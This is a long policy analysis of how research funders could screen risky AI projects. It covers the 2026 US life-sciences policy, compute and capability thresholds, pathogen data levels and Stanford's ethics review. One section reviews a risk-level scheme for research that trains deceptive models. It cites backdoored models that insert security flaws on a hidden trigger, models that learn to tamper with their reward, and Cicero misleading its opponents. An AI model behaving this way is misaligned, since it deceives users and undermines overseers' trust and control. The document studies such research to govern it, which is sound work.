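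The 2026 policy drops the lists and adds a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as the first explicit prohibition on such research. The policy's definitions call the change a move to a "risk-based approach", and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, describes it as centering on the potential consequences of research.

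The 2024 policy expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. The microbiologist running the tuberculosis project could have checked the list, confirmed that her experiment could not produce a pandemic pathogen, and proceeded. Under the 2026 policy, she has to assess hospital capacity and the chances of an escape, and two universities could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

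Lists also have a weakness, since nobody can list a microbe that does not exist yet. The 2024 policy dealt with this partly through Category 2, which included any pathogen that a researcher might modify into a pandemic threat. A test based on consequences handles new organisms better because it applies whether or not anyone has named them, but it makes it harder for scientists to tell whether they need to fill in the form. A funder could use a list for ordinary cases and a general test for unusual ones. The 2024 policy was closer to that combination than its successor is.

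### Reception and missed deadlines

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, so his view of the 2026 policy is useful because he can't be accused of opposing regulation in general. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and praised it as clearer and more specific than the older guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In 2025 he cautiously supported the executive order. He said the ways the government could implement the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

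The policy's text allows both narrow and broad readings of "substantial risk". A university that reads the term narrowly could clear nearly all research as harmless or merely "potential". One worried about losing five years of funding could refuse to submit anything that involves a pathogen and a mutation.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious diseases. ASM (2026), the main US society of microbiologists, supports oversight but objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit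 the research. The policy's defenders include NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who argued in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for assessing the risk.

The critics can cite how agencies applied the executive order, whose language the policy largely keeps. In 2025 the government paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute. The government also stopped some antibody studies that critics considered to have no direct connection to a pathogen. The number of paused projects does not prove that the pauses were wrong, but a rule meant to prevent pandemics is probably badly aimed if about half the projects it pauses concern a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

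These projects are still suspended. In its July 28 notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension once the federal review body existed and agencies had issued guidance on how to apply the policy. The review body was due by October 18, 2026, and the guidance by November 17, though the policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so an agency could claim to have until January. Neither seems to have been announced by early December, although agencies may have made progress out of public view. NIH did publish a draft biosafety policy in August, but that would replace its old guidelines on genetically altered material and does not meet either condition.

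Some of the people who will have to run the system have started work on the guidance without the government. David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz drafted a white paper on what it should contain and asked biosafety officers, research administrators and others for examples and corrections, as the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2026) announced in September.

The delay shows how much depends on the default when a deadline is missed. The plan from Sahoo and colleagues treats a missed deadline as approval, but under this policy the research stays paused when the government misses its own deadlines. Biologists have more reason to accept a pause, since an escaped pathogen can't be recalled. An AI funder that copied this default would halt projects for a year or more in a fast-moving field, and the researchers might take the work to a company.

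### The exemption for computational work

For AI, the most important passage in the 2026 policy is the one on computational research. The policy applies when a researcher proposes to create or modify a biological agent that falls into either gain-of-function category, even if the idea came from a computer. But "purely computational" (in silico) research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption expressly includes building models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

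Under the policy, a team may use federal money to train a model that designs the protein shells of viruses, which doctors can use to carry gene therapy into cells. The team may publish the model, use it to generate designs that would escape the immune system, and save those designs on a disk. The policy's restrictions apply only when someone proposes to make one of those viruses in a laboratory.

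The wording is "not prohibited" rather than "not covered", and the difference might matter. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so the team would presumably still have to sign an attestation. But both gain-of-function categories require research "with a biological agent", and a file of designs is hardly a biological agent, so the team would naturally answer no on the form.

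The exception for entities of concern applies regardless of what a model can do. If the team trained its model in a country of concern, the project would lose its federal funding even if the model only counted healthy cells, while a project whose model was made in Ohio would keep its funding even if the model could design a new virus. In terms of the two meanings of dual-use, the exception screens for who gets the technology, with no accompanying screen for misuse.

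The policy leaves the rest to an interagency group, which OSTP is to convene to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. The group has no deadline, no listed members and no stated power beyond monitoring, so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates its role by calling it an oversight body. By contrast, the federal review body must be created within 90 days and include a listed set of expertise.

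This is a small step back from the 2024 policy, which encouraged universities to review computational work, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling" the design of a pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. The university would have asked whether the research should go ahead and how to share the results responsibly. These reviews were voluntary and there was no penalty for skipping them, so the policy might have achieved little, but it did identify the kind of model universities should worry about.

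The 2026 policy gives no reason for the exemption, but there is a reasonable case for it. A computational design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a living organism, which takes materials and laboratory skill, and the government can put its controls at that step. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would add a control at the same step. Reviewing the computational work as well would burden many harmless projects at a time when the government is promoting AI in biotechnology through the Genesis Mission.

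The science of evaluating these models is also immature. Jassi Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins who favors oversight, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that there was no shared understanding of which capabilities are dangerous or how to test for them. In her written testimony for *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she added that models at the time had significant limitations. If specialists can't say what makes a model dangerous, an attestation that a model is safe provides little assurance, and it would be harsh to take away a university's funding because its attestation was wrong.

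The case against the exemption starts from the fact that other people can use the model. The policy's trigger depends on scientists applying for federal money and describing their plans truthfully, and a terrorist who downloads a published model would not apply for a grant. By the time anyone tries to build something the model has designed, the federally funded part of the work is over and the funder has lost its leverage, much as it would with the weights of the rescue drone's model.

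Pannu described models that can design new virus shells, predict how pathogens will evolve and write genetic sequences that evade safety screening software. Researchers had also used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and made working viruses from them. The ability to evade screening weakens the argument for relying only on controls on access to laboratory work, because a model might help someone get past them. Pannu complained that developers often release such models without basic safety checks, which other life scientists would not tolerate.

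Under her fairly modest proposal, Congress would let CAISI, the government's AI testing office, define "capabilities of concern" for a narrow set of biological models and revisit the definitions at least every six months. CAISI would also develop tests for use before development and before release. If a model could design many kinds of working viruses, the rules might require its makers to keep the weights private.

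The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Pannu is a senior scholar, goes further on one point. Its undated briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBIO)*, asks Congress to extend dual-use research oversight to in silico work and to the private sector. A 2024 New York Times opinion piece, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, likewise praised that year's policy but called for rules on computational tools. Yet the Johns Hopkins briefing also calls the present risks low and asks for narrow legislation, so the two sides are closer than they look. Hardly anyone wants to review all of computational biology, and the disagreement is over whether to review the few models that might pose a serious risk, and whether to begin before or after one of them proves dangerous.

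This won't be easy, because specialists disagree about what is dangerous even in specific cases. In September 2026 the Pandora Report covered Anthropic's disclosure that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan bird flu experiments with mutations that would help the virus adapt to mammals. Some security experts found this seriously alarming, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work looked like ordinary virology using mutations already found in nature.

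Even so, the exemption seems too broad. The objection that nobody can define a dangerous model justifies sparing computational work from penalties for now, but not from every requirement. A funder could require the team with the virus-shell model to tell the agency what the model can design and to have someone outside the team test it before release. The funder would not have to take away five years of the university's funding over a wrong answer.

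Computational and laboratory work are also harder to separate than the exemption implies. Pannu pointed out that NIH's biosafety guidelines assume a scientist deliberately chooses each genetic change, whereas a generative model produces designs that nobody chose. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who plans to build the best new organisms a model proposes must classify the project before applying, when the model has not yet designed anything.

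## Deciding which AI research is covered

A funder that wants to review risky AI projects has to tell applicants which projects need review. It could list topics, set a measurable threshold such as the amount of computing used in training, list dangerous capabilities, or ask someone to judge what each project might lead to. The 2026 biology policy relies mainly on judgment and exempts most computational work.

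Two hypothetical projects help to compare the options. In the first, a consortium trains a very large model on plant genomes so that breeders can develop drought-resistant wheat. In the second, a graduate student takes a published genetic model and trains it for a few more days on the genomes of viruses that infect people, hoping to predict which variants will escape a vaccine. The wheat model poses very little risk, despite its size. The student's model deserves a closer look, because predictions that help a vaccine maker prepare for a dangerous variant could also help someone choose a variant to cause harm.

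### Lists of topics

In its spending legislation for fiscal year 2023, Congress told NSF to list research areas with possible national security implications. NSF asked for advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, and JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommended against keeping such a list. Zhang's *Getting to ‘Yes’* (2024) reports that NSF then told Congress a list could be counterproductive.

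JASON's main objection was that projects on the same topic can carry very different risks. Precise clocks have military uses, for example, but a clock becomes a security concern only if it is also small and uses little power. JASON also looked at the matrix of sensitive technologies that the Department of Energy has kept for its national laboratories since 2018. Keeping the matrix current takes about as much work as maintaining guides to classified information, and the department manages it because each laboratory has its own research security staff. NSF has nothing comparable. JASON found that even with this upkeep, some projects could be classified as either robotics or AI, and only one of the two labels brought extra controls. The rescue drone could easily be such a project.

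A list of topics would cover far too much AI research, because scientists in nearly every field now train models. An entry for "artificial intelligence" would cover the wheat model, the student's model and an astronomer's program for sorting galaxies. An entry for "AI applied to viruses" would exclude the wheat model and the galaxy program but still cover a hospital's flu forecasts, and the student might avoid it by calling his project vaccine research.

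JASON would have NSF examine each project instead. The agency would ask whether releasing information about the work could have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security, and how close the technology is to practical use. JASON includes the second question because early predictions are often wrong. Physicists working on exotic materials once hoped to build invisibility cloaks, which would have had obvious military value. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the same methods helped engineers design antennas for 5G phones. Restricting the research at the start might have delayed the antennas and kept the government paying for the cloaks.

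This advice suits AI less well. JASON assumes that turning an early result into a working technology takes a lot of further investment, which gives a funder time to notice the danger. A trained model may be useful as soon as the lab finishes it, and if the lab posts the weights, others can use the model without repeating the expensive training.

### Compute thresholds

A numerical threshold removes most of the guesswork about which research is covered. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models that exceeded this threshold, the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2. The requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025.

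A lab can estimate its computing needs before it applies for a grant, and an auditor can check the records afterwards. However, the amount of computing a project uses is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. The wheat model could well exceed the threshold, while the student's few days of training would fall far below it.

Something close to the student's project has already happened. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier genomic model whose developers, as a safety measure, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on those viruses, which takes much less computing than building a model from scratch.

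A funder could close the gap by also counting the computing used to train the original model. But the grant conditions would then cover everyone who adapts a large public model, including a historian who trains one to transcribe old handwriting.

Thresholds can also be based on something closer to the harm itself. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), advice to the White House on biology rules from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites the federal definition of virulent Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds. A strain counts as virulent if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard test in day-old chicks, or if one of its proteins has a sequence typical of virulent strains. Two laboratories should therefore classify the same strain the same way. The AI equivalent would be a score on a test of what a model can do, but someone would first have to decide which abilities to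 test.

### Capabilities of concern

In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues proposed a set of "capabilities of concern" for biological AI models. They took the kinds of experiment that the 2024 US biology policy treated as risky and gave examples of how an AI model might assist each one. One example is the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen.

They would test first for abilities that could make it easier to create a pathogen that causes a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They rank toxins lower because toxins do not spread from one victim to the next. By the time they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the listed abilities in the laboratory, the design of virus variants that evade immunity.

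This approach sorts both invented projects correctly, leaving the wheat model alone and flagging the student's, whatever he calls it and however little computing power he uses. But it would also flag many vaccine researchers, because predicting immune escape is part of their job. A list written by biologists also would not cover a model that writes fraudulent emails or finds flaws in hospital software, so a funder of general AI research would need a separate list and separate specialists for each kind of harm.

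Timing is a harder problem, because a model's capabilities can only be tested once it is built, and a grant applicant has not built it yet. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models before release, with thresholds and consequences that developers set in advance. The tests are still crude. Evo 2's biosecurity evaluation, for example, reused an existing benchmark for predicting how well altered proteins work. Confirming that a new pathogen design works would require making it in a laboratory, which would create the risk that the test is meant to prevent. The US government has therefore sought "peaceful proxy" tests that use safer substitutes.

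A funder could still use a capability list at both stages. It would ask applicants whether they are aiming for a listed capability, and require grantees to test for those capabilities once the model exists.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A team can usually describe a model's training data, but not its abilities, before starting work. Basing the rules on data therefore makes it possible to decide earlier which research is covered. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model might learn from it, with stricter access at each successive level.

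| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, including activity logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, stability and evasion of diagnostic tests, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
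| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, working in a secure environment |
| 4 | How variants from families with human pandemic potential become more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Users who pass a screening in advance, with further monitoring |

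For data at the top two levels, researchers would run their code inside secure environments and take out only checked results. They could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. The rules would cover only new data and would not apply to a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when doctors need information quickly.

Evidence that training data affects a model's abilities comes from models whose developers withheld some of it. ESM3's developers left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model was poor at predicting how changes in human viruses affect their fitness. After some of the researchers behind the data levels fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying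 variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

These results support controlling data at its source, because a developer achieves little by leaving data out if anyone can download it and put it back. But they mostly concern genetic and protein sequences, which belong at Level 1, so the evidence is strongest for the level with the mildest restrictions. The stricter levels depend on the assumption that a model learns more about danger from data linking a sequence to what the virus does than from the sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if this approach proves powerful enough. Many Level 1 sequences are already public, so the student could continue with his project.

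The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues say older biology policies are too vague because they ask scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet each of Bloomfield and colleagues' own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They say, however, that a later rulebook should replace these descriptions with named virus families, data types and quantities.

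The scheme's proponents would prefer a law that binds everyone, but a funder could adopt part of the scheme now by requiring grantees who produce Level 3 or 4 data to store it securely. This would work best in fields where dangerous data is scarce and expensive to make. It would work less well for malicious software, because a model can learn to write it from ordinary code, which is all over the internet.

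### Risk levels for research on deceptive models

AI safety researchers sometimes deliberately train models to deceive, often to find out whether anyone can detect or correct the behavior. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four Deception Research Levels for this work, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

Under one definition, a system deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision or action, the person accepts the claim, the claim is false, and the system does not itself act as though the claim were true. An evaluator can test this by changing the system's inputs and observing how its behavior changes, without deciding whether a machine has beliefs. A system can meet the definition without making a false statement, for instance by leaving out information.

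If a project qualifies, the evaluator scores it from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: how many ethical principles misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest of the five scores sets the project's level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Main safeguards added | Published work that scored at this level |
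|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics approval, consent where relevant, and documentation | Agents that bluff in Liar's Poker or hide their role in a party game |
| 2 | Restricted code storage and less detail in publications | Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy |
| 3 | Detection and mitigation methods developed alongside the deception, and outside review before publication | Models that insert security flaws into code when a hidden trigger appears |
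| 4 | Notice to a regulator, outside security audits and redacted publication | An AI lobbyist that hides corporate benefits in real bills; models that learn to tamper with their own reward |

Starace and colleagues scored eight papers. In one of them, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The paper scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 on the five dimensions. The average is 2, but the highest score determines the level, so the paper is at Level 3. This rule keeps one serious danger from being averaged away, but it also allows one mistaken score to raise a project's level. If a project deserved a 2 on every dimension, and a reviewer had an independent 10% chance of scoring each one too high, the project would be placed above Level 2 about 41% of the time.

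Safety research also reached the top two levels, which is a more awkward result. The study of reward tampering tested whether models that learn small ways of cheating go on to worse ones, which developers would want to know. Starace and colleagues deliberately ignore this purpose because, they argue, later users of a published method may not share the original researcher's intentions. That is a fair reason to review such work but a weaker reason to redact it, because other developers may need the details to recognize the same behavior in their own models, where it could arise without anyone copying the paper.

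Reviewers applying the scheme would also have trouble predicting what a project will produce. Cicero's developers trained it on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest, but it still misled opponents about its plans. Starace and colleagues concede that a review of the proposal would not have flagged the project.

The researchers also scored their own work, a game character that profiles players and steers them away from their goals. About 96% of its deception used misdirection instead of false statements. They write that the design has "no demonstrated defense", yet they give it a 2 for reversibility. They gave the models with hidden triggers a 3, largely because standard safety training failed to remove the triggers. The lower score may be justified, since the game character works only in its game and would need substantial rebuilding to work elsewhere, but it would be more convincing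 if someone other than its creators had assigned it.

### How well people judge research risks

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, then the UK's largest public funder of innovation research, ran an early experiment in having applicants describe the wider risks of their own work. In a competition for nanoscience projects on capturing and using carbon, it required each applicant to submit a "risk register" listing possible effects on health, the environment and society, and rating how serious and uncertain they were. Reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion.

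According to a workshop summary from EPSRC (2010), the applicants wrote mostly about the health of their own laboratory workers. Few mentioned the environment, and none identified a future effect on society. Applicants later told interviewers that they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth", according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). Those who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other fields into their projects.

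This was one competition in another science, and the form asked about every kind of risk, not just misuse. But computer scientists given a blank box marked "possible misuse" would probably also write about dangers they already knew how to assess, as these applicants did. Some applicants took a better approach and proposed ways to spot new effects as the research went on. Workshop participants also broadly agreed that funders should assess such risks for a whole program instead of project by project. A program manager can see that ten teams are working toward the same dangerous ability, which no single team would report.

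The Institute for Progress would have the institution, rather than the principal investigator, make the first decision about whether research is covered. It also wants questionnaires, worked examples and, where possible, numerical estimates from a team of forecasters at the funding agency. These tools would make the decision easier, but giving it to an outside judge helps only if different judges tend to reach the same answer.

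Reviewers may often disagree about which AI proposals are dangerous. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies that found high variance in the decisions of ethics boards, even though those boards consider only the effects on people in a study. Starace and colleagues say they don't know how much evaluators would differ in using their scores for deceptive models, because nobody outside their team has used them. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often reviewers agree that an AI proposal is dangerous. A funder could get one fairly cheaply by giving the same 50 proposals to several panels before it makes any rule.

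AI conferences have some experience screening finished papers for ethical concerns. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, let reviewers flag papers, and thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise their statement of broader impacts or remove problematic data. The advisers could at least read the results, which a grant panel can't do because the research hasn't happened yet.

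### Screening people and affiliations

Research-security screening avoids much of this uncertainty because agencies mainly examine who will do the work. They want to know whether a foreign government might gain improper access to research, and a person's job and funding are easier to check than the future uses of a model.

*Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) divides NSF's version into three branches. In the first, staff check whether senior members of a team hold positions with, or receive support from, restricted organizations, such as companies tied to the Chinese military. In the second, they look for jobs and funding that the researchers failed to disclose. In the third, a team of five or six NSF staff and specialists considers whether the project has foreseeable national security applications, sometimes with security officials from other agencies observing.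 If they find enough risk, NSF and the university work out a plan to reduce it. For example, a researcher might give up a source of funding or report on the project more often.

NSF first planned to try this on quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and to consider AI and other fields later. At a National Academies committee meeting that Zhang covered, Rebecca Keiser, the agency's head of research security, cited a quantum computer that could break standard encryption as an obvious concern. She said the possible uses of early-stage research are often harder to determine.

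Kelvin Droegemeier, a committee member who ran the White House science office during the first Trump administration, expected applicants to word their proposals to avoid a review. The worrying parts might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Applicants would have the same incentive when answering a question about misuse.

The Defense Department uses a decision matrix, a table that matches types of researcher activity to responses such as requiring safeguards or rejecting the proposal. All the activities in this matrix and in NIH's version concern foreign ties. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, agencies conducting these reviews can require a university to remove someone from a project, or can reduce, suspend or end the award, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Federal Agency Risk Review Processes and Mitigation Plans*. NSF also intends to bar grantees from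 spending its money on collaborations with restricted organizations, although GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* notes that the plan must first go through public comment.

None of this would stop a team of US citizens with no foreign ties from publishing a dangerous model. NSF's third branch might cover it, but only if the danger looked like a national security matter.

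Canada combines a list of topics with a list of organizations. Since May 2024, its main research funders have refused any university application that aims to advance a sensitive technology if a researcher on the grant is tied to or supported by an institution connected to a foreign military or security service that could threaten Canada. Applicants must attest that they comply. The technology list has 11 broad categories, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*. Because a topic alone does not disqualify an application, the list can cover this much without blocking whole fields.

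The most useful Canadian figures come from an older policy, introduced in 2021, for research with private companies. In its first reporting period, security agencies reviewed 48 applications and found that 32 posed risks nobody could adequately reduce, so the funder refused them (Government of Canada, 2023). In the year to March 2024, the policy covered 1,140 applications, according to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*. Funders sent 24, about 2%, for a national security review. Of those 24, funders refused four on security grounds, seven went ahead with the safeguards the applicants had proposed, and 13 needed more safeguards. Four of those 13 later failed on scientific merit.

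Fewer refusals could mean that applicants had dropped risky partners before applying, or that they had learned how to fill in the form. There is some evidence of learning, since the share of applicants who correctly identified their project's risks rose from 47% to 65% in a year. About a third still got it wrong, even though the form asks about a known partner and a published list of technologies, which are much easier to assess than how strangers might misuse an unfinished model.

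Universities do much of the checking. University of Calgary staff reviewed 622 applications in the first year of the 2024 policy, according to the university's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*.

### What a committee would have to read

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 AI proposals in a year and 50 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows the real number. Its screen catches 80% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which would be impressive given the record so far. The screen flags 40 dangerous proposals and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the roughly 538 proposals sent to the committee are dangerous.

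That comes to about ten proposals a week, of which roughly one in 13 is dangerous. If each took ten person-hours to review, the work would occupy about three people full-time, which a national funder could afford. It would be harder to keep reviewers alert when nearly everything they read is harmless.

The committee will also make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 40 dangerous proposals and about 500 harmless ones, and stops 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would stop 36 dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones, so most of the projects it stopped would be harmless. This is a good reason to ask for safeguards before refusing a project, as NSF and Canada usually do.

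Ten dangerous proposals never reach the committee. The funder could audit unflagged proposals to find them, but if it checked a quarter, the maximum under the 2026 biology policy, it would read nearly 2,400 proposals to find two or three of the ten.

A better screen could flag fewer harmless proposals or catch more dangerous ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless proposals, the committee would receive about 140 cases, 29% of them dangerous. If it instead caught 95% of dangerous proposals but still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the committee would have slightly more to read, but the screen would miss only two or three dangerous projects. A narrower definition mostly reduces the number of harmless proposals flagged, and may make it harder to catch more of the dangerous ones.

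The funder can also save work by screening proposals after peer review. NSF's quantum pilot was designed to do this, although JASON had suggested identifying sensitive projects before peer review. NSF funds just over 11,000 of the more than 43,000 proposals it receives each year in all fields. If about a quarter of the 10,000 AI proposals passed peer review, and dangerous ones passed at the same rate as the rest, the committee would receive about 140 cases instead of 538. The funder would learn less about the projects it rejected, but it has little power over those.

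Requiring a project to meet two conditions, as Canada does, would reduce false alarms further. A funder could flag a project only if the team is seeking a listed capability or using restricted data, and also plans to share the model outside the team. The wheat model would not be flagged, and the student would face a review if he planned to publish his model's weights. Some dangerous projects would still escape review because no one foresaw what their models could do, so the award should also include a reporting duty like the biology policy's 24-hour rule and require the team to withhold the model until someone has reviewed it.

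## Review committees and the power to veto

Once a screen flags a project, a committee has to decide what to do about it. The estimates above assumed the committee would stop 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, but nobody seems to have measured those rates for a committee reviewing AI research. They would depend on who the members are, what they read and how many must agree to stop a project.

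### Choices in designing a committee

Either the university or a national committee could review the graduate student's proposal to train a genetic model on viruses that infect people. University reviewers can visit the lab, question the student and check on the work later. But the university also wants the grant, and a committee at another university might reach the opposite decision about an identical project. A national committee would apply one standard and could recruit specialists in viral evolution whom a small university does not employ. It might also notice that six labs had asked to build nearly the same model. But it would probably be slower and would know each lab mainly from its paperwork. The 2026 biology policy uses committees at both levels.

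An advisory committee gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore, while a binding committee can stop a project. Between these, a funder could keep the right to overrule its committee but be required to publish its reasons. Or the committee's refusals could be final while its approvals remained open to reversal, as with US ethics boards.

Choosing members means trading off knowledge against independence. The people who best understand the student's model probably build similar ones, and they may be his friends or compete with him for funding. Outsiders have less at stake but are easier to mislead. Some funders might also want members who speak for the people a misused model would hurt. Such members are fairly easy to identify for a surveillance tool aimed at a particular group, but much harder for a model that could help cause a pandemic, which could hurt anyone.

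Committees mostly read what applicants write. A student who has never thought about misuse will leave it out, and one who has may leave it out to improve their chances of getting the grant. A committee could also ask for the training data, test results from earlier models, or a second opinion from someone with no stake in the project.

Appeals usually correct only mistaken refusals. The student will complain if the committee wrongly refuses him, but if it wrongly approves him, the people at risk will probably never hear about the decision. A funder could fix this by letting a committee member who voted against an approval take the case to the appeals body.

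### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The fullest public record of AI grants that depend on such a review comes from Stanford University. Since 2020, its Ethics and Society Review has worked with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research by Stanford faculty and does not release a grant until the review is over. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*, Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who co-chairs the review, called applications for internal funding the "one point of leverage" its founders had.

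*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Each applicant submitted a statement, usually about a page long, on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The statement also had to give principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design followed them. The founders added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

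HAI judged the proposals on merit and forwarded only those it wanted to fund. At least two faculty panelists read each one, one from the project's broad field and one from a different field. They wrote comments and scored their level of concern from 1 to 5. The chairs used the scores, which the researchers never saw, to choose the hardest cases for a panel meeting. After the meeting, the panel recommended some projects immediately and asked other teams to respond to its concerns. Panelists commented anonymously in the first round, and the chairs handled later exchanges, to avoid conflict between colleagues. The panel could recommend against funding, but HAI made the final decision. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange between panel and researchers takes one to two weeks.

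The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams (29%) to respond at least once, and three of the seed teams went through several rounds. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One seed team wanted to detect stress at work. The researchers recognized that oppressive employers or governments could use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team replied with a plan for protecting its data, which did not address what a company might later do with the technology. The panel accepted the team's eventual promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This was a small concession, because an employer could copy the technique without those features.

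Another team was building models to interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability research. An authoritarian state might use these models for mass surveillance, but the researchers argued that such states could already collect the necessary data. The panelists objected that naming a threat does not prevent it, but they approved the project without requiring a reply.

Stanford HAI (2024) describes a later case in a letter to NSF about the research-ethics section of the CHIPS and Science Act. A team wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and examples in the review's instructions helped them realize that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They offered to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate,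 and asked the panel for help, which led the review's staff to start work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel had no veto but still got the researchers to do a good deal of extra work, although they were clearly willing to do it.

### What the Stanford results can show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects and received replies from 23 projects. Of those who replied to the survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, including 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a response during the review. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

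Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. The interval allows for chance in a small sample but not for differences between the people who replied and those who did not. The share for all 35 projects would be about 38% if the review had influenced none of the 12 projects with no reply, and about 72% if it had influenced all of them.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Researchers often revise a project after applying, and some would have thought about its ethics anyway. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the participants' attitudes before the review, and that a few had applied partly because of it. Participants may also have been polite about a process run by their colleagues, although researchers from outside the panel and the funding program conducted the follow-up interviews. The survey shows that busy academics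 will put up with such a review and that many believe it affected their work, but not how many projects would have turned out differently without it or whether the changes made misuse less likely.

The interviews, with 16 researchers from 15 projects, support a more cautious conclusion. Four could name a concrete change from the review. One was considering making privacy the project's main research question. Six others had barely started work and expected the review to have an effect later. One researcher could not act on the panel's comments because they concerned data the team had already collected, which is a good reason to review projects early.

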